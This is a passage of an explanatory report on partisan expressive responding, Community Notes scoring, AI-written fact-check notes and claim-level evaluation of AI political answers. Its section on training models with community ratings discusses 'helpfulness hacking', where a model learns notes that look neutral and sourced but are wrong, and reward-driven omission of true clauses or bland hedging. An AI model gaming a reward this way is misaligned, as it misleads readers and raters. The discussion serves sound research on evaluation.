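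*When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) reports the opposite for inflation. Between September 2024 and March 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump, Democrats who were offered no money for accuracy raised their average forecast from 1.7% to 11.6%. Republicans who were offered none lowered theirs from 6.0% to −2.1%, meaning they expected prices to fall. Among people who could earn up to $10 a year later for an accurate forecast, the gap between the two parties' distributions of forecasts was about 70% smaller.

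The larger reward may explain part of the difference. Another possibility is that few people have a firm view about next year's inflation, which would make them more likely to give the answer that favors their party. Graham's participants also gave less stable answers about inflation than about growth.

Some partisan claims seem to be sincere. Graham and Yair (2023) tested whether Republicans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election believed it. In tests that did not involve payment, none of the estimated effects among Republicans exceeded two percentage points, and three of the five were in the opposite direction from what insincere answers would produce. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seems to have believed it.

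### What this means for unpaid votes

Participants in Polis and similar consultations earn nothing for accuracy, so some of their votes on factual statements are probably expressive. Such votes would make an awkward fact look more divisive than it is. Suppose 62% of the supporters of rent control and 90% of its opponents agree that the number of flats fell. If an incentive for accuracy cut this 28-point gap by a third, and only supporters changed their votes, their agreement would rise to 71% and the statement would pass the council's threshold.

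Paying every voter would be expensive, and an organiser would need to know the correct answers first. Asking people to be accurate is cheaper, but in Graham's review it reduced partisan gaps by only about 2% of the scale on average, compared with 6% for payment. The wording of a statement may matter too. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions, the effect of their incentives fell by about half, although this could have been due to chance. An organiser could write "The number of flats for rent fell between 2019 and 2023" without mentioning the mayor who brought in rent control.

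People may also vote against a fact because they have had no chance to give their opinion. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four surveys asking a total of 10,614 people in the United States and Israel to classify statements as fact or opinion. Some participants could first say whether they agreed with the statement or thought it accurate, and in three of the four surveys this significantly reduced the differences between political camps. The researchers estimated that answers given to express an opinion had inflated those differences by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel.

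However, the classifications did not become more accurate. Some people stopped giving wrong answers that suited their side, but others stopped giving right answers they had chosen only for that reason. Graham and Yair call the first case hidden knowledge and the second hidden ignorance. The council could borrow the method by letting residents vote on "It made housing worse" before they see the statements about rents and flats. This might increase agreement on the facts, but the increase would not be evidence that residents knew them. Graham's review also gives reason for caution, since it found consistent effects in only one of the five articles that used the method.

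### Accepting the fact and keeping the conclusion

Even sincere agreement on a fact may change little. Malka and Adelman (2023), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the factual beliefs people report are often interchangeable justifications for allegiances that stay the same. Someone who gives up one justification can replace it with another.

In an early study, *Same facts, different interpretations* (2007), Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues questioned the same people repeatedly during the Iraq war. Most had similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, but Democrats and Republicans interpreted those facts differently, and their interpretations drove their opinions of how the government was handling the war. People who knew more were better at finding interpretations that supported their existing views.

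Nyhan and Reifler (2010) point out that the participants were students, and they object to how the study separated facts from interpretations. Gaines and colleagues counted the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a fact, and the belief that Iraq had hidden or moved them as an interpretation. But whether Iraq moved its weapons is also a factual question, and the evidence did not support the claim that it had. The students agreed on the facts partly because the researchers had defined the fact so narrowly. An organiser who asks people to vote on "Inspectors found no weapons" may get wide agreement, but "Iraq had no weapons" divides people and matters much more to whether the war was justified.

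Accepting the more informative fact does not necessarily lead partisans to the same conclusion either. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Gary Jacobson, who found that even Republicans who rejected the claims behind the war supported it more than Democrats did.

When partisans accept the same facts about the economy, they often disagree about the cause instead. In a 2015 article, part of his dissertation *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016), the Danish political scientist Martin Bisgaard found that partisans revised their view of the economy as it changed during a crisis, but were selective about whom they blamed. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2019) summarises four experiments he then ran in the United States and Denmark. Participants read good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different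 parties changed their view of the economy in the same way, then credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure. They also read credible arguments about whether the government was responsible, and found the same argument more persuasive when it suited their party.

People can also accept a fact and give it little weight. During the 2016 US election campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed participants journalists' corrections of claims Trump had made in his convention speech and a debate (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*). The corrections made participants' factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change their opinions of him.

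Partisans may also decide that a fact is irrelevant. The Conversation's *A tale of two GDPs* reports that when the stock market's performance doesn't fit partisans' view of the economy, they become less likely to think the market matters.

A supporter of rent control who accepts that the number of flats fell could respond in the same ways, by blaming rising interest rates, saying that the loss was small compared with what tenants saved, or arguing that the council should judge the policy by evictions instead. Some of these replies might be right. A voter can reasonably support a candidate who got one figure wrong, and the number of flats is not the only thing that matters in housing. The behaviour Bisgaard found is harder to defend, because people changed their standard for a good argument depending on which party it helped.

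The council could also put some of these replies to a vote, such as "Interest rates caused most of the fall". But people who accept that rent control caused the fall can still dispute how much it matters.

### When both sides are wrong

In an October 2023 Gallup poll, majorities of both parties (92% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats) wrongly said there was more crime in the United States than a year earlier. The FBI later estimated that violent crime fell by about 3% in 2023 and that property crime also fell. The false statement would have missed the council's 70% threshold, but an organiser who required only a majority in each group would have published it as common ground. The product of the two rates is 0.53, almost the same as for the better of the two statements in the Polis example.

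Payment cannot correct this kind of error if people have no better information to reveal. Fewer than 3% of respondents in Prior and colleagues' survey could estimate the US poverty rate to within one percentage point, so the great majority of both parties must have been wrong. A measure of partisan bias can miss such errors. If everyone overstates poverty under a Republican president, the Democrats' errors are congenial and the Republicans' are uncongenial. With equal numbers in each party, the errors cancel out and the measured bias is zero.

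Across the 242 questions in Graham's review, the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's had a correlation of 0.81, so the parties usually gave high or low answers to the same questions. This does not show that the shared answers were correct or that the parties agreed on any particular question. The correlation would be perfect even if Republicans' answers were always exactly ten points higher.

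People can share an error because they get the same news. In February 2007 the Associated Press asked 1,002 American adults how many US soldiers and Iraqi civilians had died in Iraq. The median guess for soldiers was 2,974, close to the true figure of about 3,100. The median guess for civilians was 9,890, but several estimates put the number at least ten times higher. Uneven reporting of the two death tolls may explain the difference in accuracy.

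Outside information can correct errors that people sincerely believe. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that even Trump's supporters changed their views on claims of election fraud when the researchers randomly assigned them to see fact-checks. Beliefs of the same kind had hardly changed in Graham and Yair's tests. A fact-check gives people new information, whereas a reward or an appeal for accuracy can only bring out what they already think.

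Offering people a choice of sources may be less effective. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* describes an experiment in which participants picked one of five news articles before judging whether a statement was true. One article came from a specialist source, two from mainstream outlets, and one each from left-wing and right-wing outlets. A substantial partisan divide remained. Rholes and Wabitsch report that payment reduced it by about a third.

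An organiser could therefore attach a specific source to each factual statement before the vote. This also makes the writer specify what the statement means. "Crime is rising" could refer to murders or car thefts, and to last year or the last decade, while "The FBI's estimate of violent crime was higher in 2023 than in 2022" has one meaning and is clearly true or false. Where no official figure exists, experts can estimate how strong the evidence is, as they did for phones and teenagers.

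The result of checking whether a statement is true should appear next to the level of agreement on it, because neither can replace the other. Most strong Democrats in 1988 would not accept a true statement about unemployment, and majorities of both parties in 2023 accepted a false one about crime.

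## Community Notes: rating a short factual note as a whole

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a factual note of up to 280 characters, not counting links, and usually cites a source. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

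Twitter, now X, began with a pilot of 500 people in January 2021. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues who built the system, describes an early rule that 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". A simple count is easy to manipulate, and a large political camp can decide the result alone, so the team replaced it with a bridging algorithm. Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since adopted similar systems.

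### How X scores a note

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts the rating that each person would give each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a general constant, the same for every rating
- i_u is the rater term, which is high for people who find most notes helpful
- i_n is the note term, which is high for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint
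- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side

The software chooses the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so nobody has to state a party. Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that, in practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors to right-leaning ones.

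Unlike Polis, the algorithm places everyone on a line, so it doesn't need a set number of opinion groups. X uses only one line "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A note could therefore pass even if it divides people in another way, such as tenants from landlords.

Suppose someone posts that rent control has wiped out half the city's flats, and two volunteers write notes. The angry note reads, "This account lies about rent control, which protects thousands of tenants." The register note reads, "The city's register shows 12% fewer flats for rent in 2023 than in 2019, not 50%." Group A supports rent control and has 80 raters, each with a factor of −0.5. Group B opposes it and has 20 raters, each with a factor of +0.5. The general constant is 0.3, all the rater terms are 0, and nobody chooses "somewhat helpful".

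| | Helpful, group A | Helpful, group B | Helpful, all raters | Note term | Note's viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry note | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.25 | −0.8 |
| Register note | 80% | 70% | 78% | 0.45 | −0.1 |

For the angry note, the predictions match both groups' ratings if 0.3 + i_n − 0.5f_n = 0.95 and 0.3 + i_n + 0.5f_n = 0.15. Adding the equations gives a note term of 0.25, and subtracting them gives a factor of −0.8. The angry note has slightly more total approval, but in the model, group A's viewpoint accounts for much of it.

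The note term is the helpfulness score, and a note needs at least 0.40 to appear. The register note passes and the angry one fails. A score of −0.08 or less marks a note as not helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), and a note with a score in between "needs more ratings". X's live system adds safeguards, such as requiring a note's viewpoint factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

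In this simple case, the note term is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus the constant. Higher approval in one group can therefore make up for lower approval in the other. A note that everyone in group A and 60% of group B found helpful would score 0.50 and pass, but it would fail the council's test of 70% in each group.

The table leaves out the penalty, which pulls note terms towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that contribute nothing to the score. If a note has *k* ratings, and its term would be *r* without the penalty, its actual score is roughly:

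i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

The register note would score 0.31 after 20 ratings and 0.41 after 100, and it would need 72 ratings to pass. A "helpful" rating can even lower a note's score. If a rater is so generous, or so close to the note's viewpoint, that the model predicts a rating of 0.7 before accounting for the note's quality, a rating of 1 leaves only 0.3 to credit to the note. That lowers the average of a note near the threshold.

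### Helpful rather than true

A note is usually larger than an atomic statement, because it can contain several facts, but smaller than a verdict. The register note includes no judgment of whether rent control was a good policy. As with a joint statement, people rate the text as a whole, so one disputed clause can keep the whole note from being shown. Suppose the register note's writer adds "and high interest rates caused most of the fall", and group B's approval drops from 70% to 30%. The note term falls to 0.25, and readers never see the 12% figure, although group B still accepts it.

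Raters can tick reasons such as "Incorrect information", but these apply to the whole note and do not identify which clause a rater disputes. Scoring each claim separately, as some researchers do with AI answers, would show that only the clause about interest rates was in dispute.

Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which is different from whether it is true. The designers avoid the term "fact check" and say they aim to inform people. Coleman doubts that a correct note is worth showing if people will find it biased and learn nothing from it. Baxter argues that the method still produces accurate notes, because people who have often disagreed tend to find a note helpful only if it is accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but vaccines are unusually well researched. In 2023, majorities of both American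 parties wrongly believed that crime had risen, so a true note saying that it had fallen might have seemed unhelpful to both.

Asking about helpfulness discourages platitudes, which is a clear advantage over asking for agreement. "Everyone deserves a decent home" could do well in Polis, but it would be useless under a post about the number of flats. Raters do reject notes for adding nothing. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which analyzed data from September 2025 to March 2026, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason for 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI-written notes and 42.4% of those on human ones. Some of the rejected notes were accurate, including one that explained where a meme character came from under a post that was only a joke.

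Specific corrections can pass even on divisive subjects. Baxter gives the example of a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current conflict. The magazine interviewer looked through some notes and had the impression, without counting, that the polarised ones tended to make broad claims, such as that the 2020 US election was fair, while the helpful ones corrected a particular statistic or photograph. But a specific correction may contribute little to the wider dispute, since knowing that a video is old does not show who is to blame for the current war.

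### How many notes never appear

Most notes never reach the public. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that X showed no note on 91% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one, though it also says that 12.5% of such posts did display a note, which would make the figure 87.5%. In Laprevotte's more recent data, which count notes instead of posts, X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes created between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%. The share of posts left without a note is probably smaller than the share of notes left unpublished, because a post with three proposed notes needs only one to pass. Meta published 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms.

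Some of the nine in ten notes lost may have caused no disagreement. R Street Institute found that raters had rejected only 4.1% of human-written notes as unhelpful, while 79.5% were still classed as needing more ratings. That category includes notes that few people had rated and notes that a filter holds back because their support comes mainly from one side. For AI-written notes, the institute's figures imply that the filter accounts for about two thirds of the category. The other side may not have objected to the filtered notes, because it may not have rated them.

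Laprevotte separated notes with too little support from notes with too few ratings. Among 529,847 unresolved notes that met the basic model's other conditions, 33.7% would reach 0.40 if further ratings resembled the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if it has at least as much support as, and no more opposition than, five notes that X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X published, an increase of 39%. X sometimes shows notes to people at random, and these people rated the added notes "helpful" 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that X published but the new rule would not have. However, the new rule is easier to manipulate. Five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they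 targeted published, compared with 4.0% under X's rule. A good part of the loss of helpful notes therefore comes from a shortage of ratings and from caution about manipulation, not from disagreement about facts.

### Merging several notes into one

De and colleagues suspected that useful notes also fail because they sound partisan, or because each contains only part of the context. They built a system that combines several proposed notes into one text, called a Supernote:

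1. A language model writes 100 drafts from different selections of the existing notes.
2. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how a random sample of raters would rate each draft, given their viewpoints and generosity.
3. The software uses these predictions to calculate each draft's note term.
4. It discards drafts that are argumentative, speculative or too long, or that contain new links, and picks the highest-scoring one that remains.

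Unlike the Habermas Machine's simulated election, this one looks for support from people with different viewpoints.

One post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One note on it said the president had no authority to cancel debt and could not keep the promise. Another said "He's not going to do it", and a third mentioned a plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote kept the point about authority and the plan, with a source for each, but dropped both predictions about the promise. Only the factual claims remained, as in the rent control vote. The Supernote also changed "does not have authority" to a lack of authority to act "unilaterally". This wording is easier to accept because it allows for action by Congress, and it is arguably more accurate.

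De and colleagues asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants did not know which was which and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. They rated the Supernotes 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for the existing notes, and thought the Supernotes covered the key points better and had better sources.

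People were judging usefulness, not agreement, so an extra fact could increase support for a note as well as reduce it. The choice of draft also mattered. In a follow-up, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft based on the same notes 59.1% of the time.

The choice of posts favoured the Supernotes, because the experiment included only posts for which the scoring model had predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and score above 0.40. Based on participants' actual ratings, the average Supernote scored 0.32 and the average existing note 0.24. Each note had only about five ratings, so these scores do not reliably indicate which notes X would have displayed. The system does not check whether the linked sources support the merged text.

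### A field test of AI-written notes

In 2025 X began letting outside developers' AI systems propose notes, which people rate the same way as notes written by people. Li and Bakker ran such a system from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, and wrote one if it did. It produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

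| Raters | "Helpful" ratings, AI notes | "Helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes did better with all three groups, but their advantage was only about 6 percentage points among right-leaning raters, compared with 11 on the left and 13 in the centre. Li and Bakker also fitted an equation to the individual ratings. In that equation, the advantage is about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale for a rater in the centre or with a viewpoint factor of −0.5, but only about 0.01 for a rater at +0.5. Further to the right, the equation predicts that people will prefer the human notes.

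Despite these better ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. This is probably because AI notes tend to appear later and receive fewer ratings. AI systems can write a note only after enough users have flagged the post, so where a post had notes of both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

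To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher (0.21 versus 0.18). But people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time, and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons. The advantage therefore seems real but modest. It remains somewhat uncertain because nobody knows which note people read first, and what they learned from one may have affected how they rated the other.

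The R Street Institute reports a much larger difference for all 24 active AI writers on X. It found that 18.0% of their notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Unlike Li and Bakker, it compared notes on different posts, so part of the gap may come from which posts the AI writers choose.

The AI notes in the field test were also longer than the human ones and cited more sources. R Street Institute found the same across the platform. AI notes had a median of 363 characters and an average of 2.2 links, compared with 245 characters and 1.4 links for human notes. The fuller notes were also more widely accepted, which is evidence that a text can win agreement across a political divide without leaving things out.

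But length and links are only rough measures of content. A long note can be mostly background with one small correction, and neither study counted the facts in the notes or independently checked whether they were true. Raters also found the AI notes less biased and their sources better, so it is unclear whether they preferred the extra content or the neutral tone. The subject seems to matter too, since the AI notes had a clear advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where there are plenty of authoritative sources, but little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

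### Training a model on the ratings

Developers often train language models on people's preferences, for example by asking a small group of raters which of two answers is better. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using Community Notes ratings instead, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft. The software would use these predictions to calculate the draft's expected note term, and training would reward the writing model for drafts where that term is high. The Supernotes system uses a similar score to choose among finished drafts, whereas this training would change what the model writes.

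Several members of this group work on Community Notes at X, but they worry about "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They also expect that a model trained only to maximise the score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Large numbers of AI notes could overwhelm the raters and discourage human writers.

In the worked example, the register note under the post about rent control scores 0.45 without the clause about interest rates and 0.25 with it. Training with such a reward would therefore teach the model to leave the clause out, whether or not it was true.

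Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or framing. They further suggest having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters can spot errors. The debate might help with accuracy. Rewarding novelty seems less likely to keep notes informative, since a model can write many notes that differ in style but contain little information.

Later results come from related systems. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a training method with the same name, but the method uses citations to scientific papers as feedback. Citations show how much attention a paper received, not whether opposed groups accept it.

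Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, comes closer to seeking agreement on single factual statements. X's language model, Grok, drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. The feedback changes the note but does not retrain the model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement, so the revisions mostly dealt with matters that evidence could settle.

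The final versions scored higher than the first drafts. In 285 revisions that De and colleagues could analyse in detail, scores rose by an extra 0.085 when Grok adopted a challenge to the draft's main claim. Formatting changes had almost the same effect (0.081), so a higher score does not necessarily mean a note became more accurate or informative.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes from the same period. Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect its own ratings, and most people who rated a first version did not rate the second. Even counting all its versions, the median collaborative note had five raters, too few to show whether both sides would have accepted it.

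## Rating a model's answer claim by claim

In most tests of how AI models answer political questions, raters judge each answer as a whole, as Community Notes raters do with notes. These answers are usually much longer than a note, so a single score for slant or fairness covers many different claims. An alternative is to split the answer into claims and ask people on both sides about each one.

### Scores for whole answers

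Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Participants perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, participants found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

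In November 2025, Anthropic released a different kind of test, which gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposite sides and uses an AI system to grade the responses. One pair in eWeek's *Anthropic* asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. The grader checks whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged, and separately records whether the model acknowledges counterarguments and how often it refuses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* lists even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4, but Fortune (2025) reports 94% for one of those Claude models, Sonnet 4.5.

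Small differences between such scores may reflect the grader as much as the model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to 11 models in 16 languages and found that 14.5% of 12,318 pairs were uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs. When AI judges from three developers graded the same pairs, the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a wider spread than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's test. But the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured.

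Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring cross-group agreement in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then showed them AI answers to real questions from Reddit. Because they knew each person's position, they could compare approval among people who disagreed about the issue itself, instead of relying on party labels. They define the most neutral answer as one where no other answer gets higher approval from both sides, and where the two sides' approval is as equal as possible.

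The researchers tested each model's ordinary answer, along with three kinds that they had GPT-5.4 write to order. These are the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

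The balanced answer had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. On 60% of the issues, it was the most neutral of the eight answers tested, so people approved of it only slightly less than an answer that took their side. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval was 26% lower.

### How these scores can reward hedging

Suppose a resident asks a model whether rent control made housing worse, and the model replies, "This is a complex issue, and there are strong arguments on both sides." Few people would find this answer slanted, but it contains no information about housing.

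Several of the tests would reward such a reply. Amayuelas and colleagues' version of the even-handedness test counts two equal refusals as even, just like two equally good arguments. Anthropic reports refusals separately, which helps, but its measure of counterarguments checks for words such as "however" and "although", which a model can use without adding any facts. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes a yes-or-no measure of whether an answer recognises that a question is debatable, which the reply about rent control would pass.

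In Hall's study, the neutral answers that people trusted more were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". But at least some of them also gave strong arguments from both sides, as one of Google's answers on the death penalty did before concluding that there was no widespread consensus. The study therefore doesn't show that people liked the hedging itself. Hall has since warned, in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, that some models put so much emphasis on offering all sides that users may be left with "no clear sense of what's actually going on".

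Participants in Stray and colleagues' study rarely disliked the balanced answers, but those who did complained more often about clarity and false balance than people who disliked the ordinary answers. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." The researchers chose questions about values, where giving both sides is easier to defend than on a factual question such as whether the number of flats fell.

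A single score also can't show what people objected to. Stray and colleagues asked participants separately about approval, bias, fairness and whether the answer included their view, but the ratings all moved together. The written comments were more specific. One person objected to Claude's description of a view on birthright citizenship as "deeply difficult to defend", a phrase that a developer could not have identified as the problem from that person's ratings alone.

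### From an answer to a list of claims

Researchers who check AI answers for factual errors already split them into claims. Suppose a model answers the question about rent control like this: "Rent control slowed rent rises for sitting tenants. It also led landlords to sell, and the number of flats for rent fell by 12% between 2019 and 2023. On balance, it was a mistake." Claim decomposition would process the answer in five steps:

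1. Split it into single assertions. The second sentence contains two, one about landlords and one about the number of flats.
2. Make each claim readable alone. "It also led landlords to sell" becomes "Rent control in the city led landlords to sell".
3. Drop what evidence cannot check. "On balance, it was a mistake" goes, because it is a value judgement.
4. Judge each remaining claim against evidence, such as the city's housing register.
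5. Combine the judgements into a score for the answer.

*CREDENCE* (2026) automates the first two steps. For example, it splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and Nobel Prize into two claims, then replaces the "He" at the start of the second with his name. It also looks for near-duplicates so that the same claim does not count twice. On the third step, *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that checking everything could unfairly penalise a model for including examples or hypothetical cases, which nobody can verify.

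The claims add up quickly. Zhang and colleagues found 4,956 atomic claims in 500 long answers, about ten per answer. They classified 258 of the 2,907 sentences as opinions and left them out. Leaving out opinions makes sense for checking facts, but in a political answer they may be what the user most wanted. An organiser could list them separately so that readers can see which parts of the answer the score does not cover.

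The best-known score for the fifth step comes from *FActScore* (2023). If an answer *y* contains the set of atomic facts A, its score is the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A)

A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this score: whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. These assumptions suit simple biographies better than political disputes. Two studies may disagree about whether rent control caused the loss of flats, and that claim matters far more to the council than the year the policy began.

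*FActScore* also acknowledges that the measure covers precision but not recall, so a model can improve its score by stating fewer facts. Later systems tried to correct this by choosing a number *K* of facts that a good answer should contain. Recall is then the number of supported facts divided by *K*, capped at 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a short answer has three supported facts and no errors, while a longer one has six supported facts and two unsupported ones. If *K* is 8, the short answer scores 0.55 and the longer one 0.75. If *K* is 3, the short answer scores 1 and the longer one 0.86. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) measured only precision in *TriQua* because they thought choosing *K* was too subjective.

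### How finely to split

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping claims small and keeping their context. Their example is a sentence that gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. "France has a population of 64.5 million" is simpler, but it leaves out the year and the exclusion, which a checker needs. If the claim keeps both, a mistake about the year makes the whole claim wrong, even if the rest is right.

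They solve this by keeping the conditions attached to the main fact but scoring them separately. The sentence about France then has three parts, and an error in the year makes one of them false. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the resulting scores correlated at 0.89–0.91 with scores based on human judgements, depending on which model did the checking. The scores' average error was 4–10% smaller than that of a method that scores each claim as a whole.

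Voters could use the same approach. A resident who accepts that the number of flats fell but doubts the 12% figure has to reject the whole claim. If the resident could mark the figure as the disputed part, the council would learn that both sides accept that the number fell and disagree only about how much.

Other recent work shows that splitting claims too little or too much can cause mistakes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system tended to accept claims with several parts when it had evidence for only some of the parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting too aggressively removes context. Its method uses the pieces to organise the evidence, then compares that evidence with the full claim.

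Splitting also requires better evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting greatly improved results when the checker had evidence matched to each smaller claim and reliable judgements about whether each was true. When the evidence related only to the original claim, or the judgements were unreliable, splitting helped less and sometimes made the results worse. One newspaper article about rent control may therefore not be enough to check eight claims about rent control.

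### Claims and neutrality in news answers

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of rating on about 12,500 answers from four models available in May 2026. Software extracted claims from the answers and kept only those that were specific, made a single assertion, were understandable alone and were faithful to the answer. An AI judge with web access then checked each claim. A second AI judge assessed whether the whole answer was neutral, using standards the researchers developed with journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals.

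| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Answers judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 82.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 70.1% |

ChatGPT was the most accurate of the four models but ranked third for neutrality, so a neutrality score is a poor substitute for checking facts. Accuracy rankings also depend on whether false claims or answers containing them are counted. Claude made false claims at a higher rate than Grok, but a slightly smaller share of its answers contained one. Grok's answers had more claims, and therefore more chances to include a false one.

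Judging a single claim was no easier than judging a whole answer. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.72 for neutrality but only 0.39 for the truth of claims. Wilde and colleagues explain that the experts mostly disagreed about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Even with this claim isolated, the experts still had to decide what would count as "most".

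The experts also had to mark a claim true unless evidence clearly contradicted it, even if the claim was ambiguous. A vague claim such as "Rent control affected the housing market" would easily be marked true, while a precise figure could be marked false. The share of true claims can therefore favour answers with little content, just as a whole-answer score can.

### Asking both sides about each claim

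A combined design would use the steps for splitting an answer and add votes from opposed groups. The organisers would first sort raters by their position on the issue, as Stray and colleagues did, instead of by party. Raters from each side would then mark every claim as "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "don't know". A claim's agreement score would be the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates. The organisers would still have to check each claim against evidence.

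Researchers have built and tested the main parts of this design, but usually apart from each other:

| Project | What people or models judged | How it measured agreement or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | whole AI answers | approval from people on each side |
| Wilde and colleagues | claims from AI answers | AI checks against evidence, tested against experts |
| Konya and colleagues | separate statements by peacebuilders | the lowest agreement in any group |
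| Capraro and colleagues | claims from a book, then texts about them | the share of all experts |

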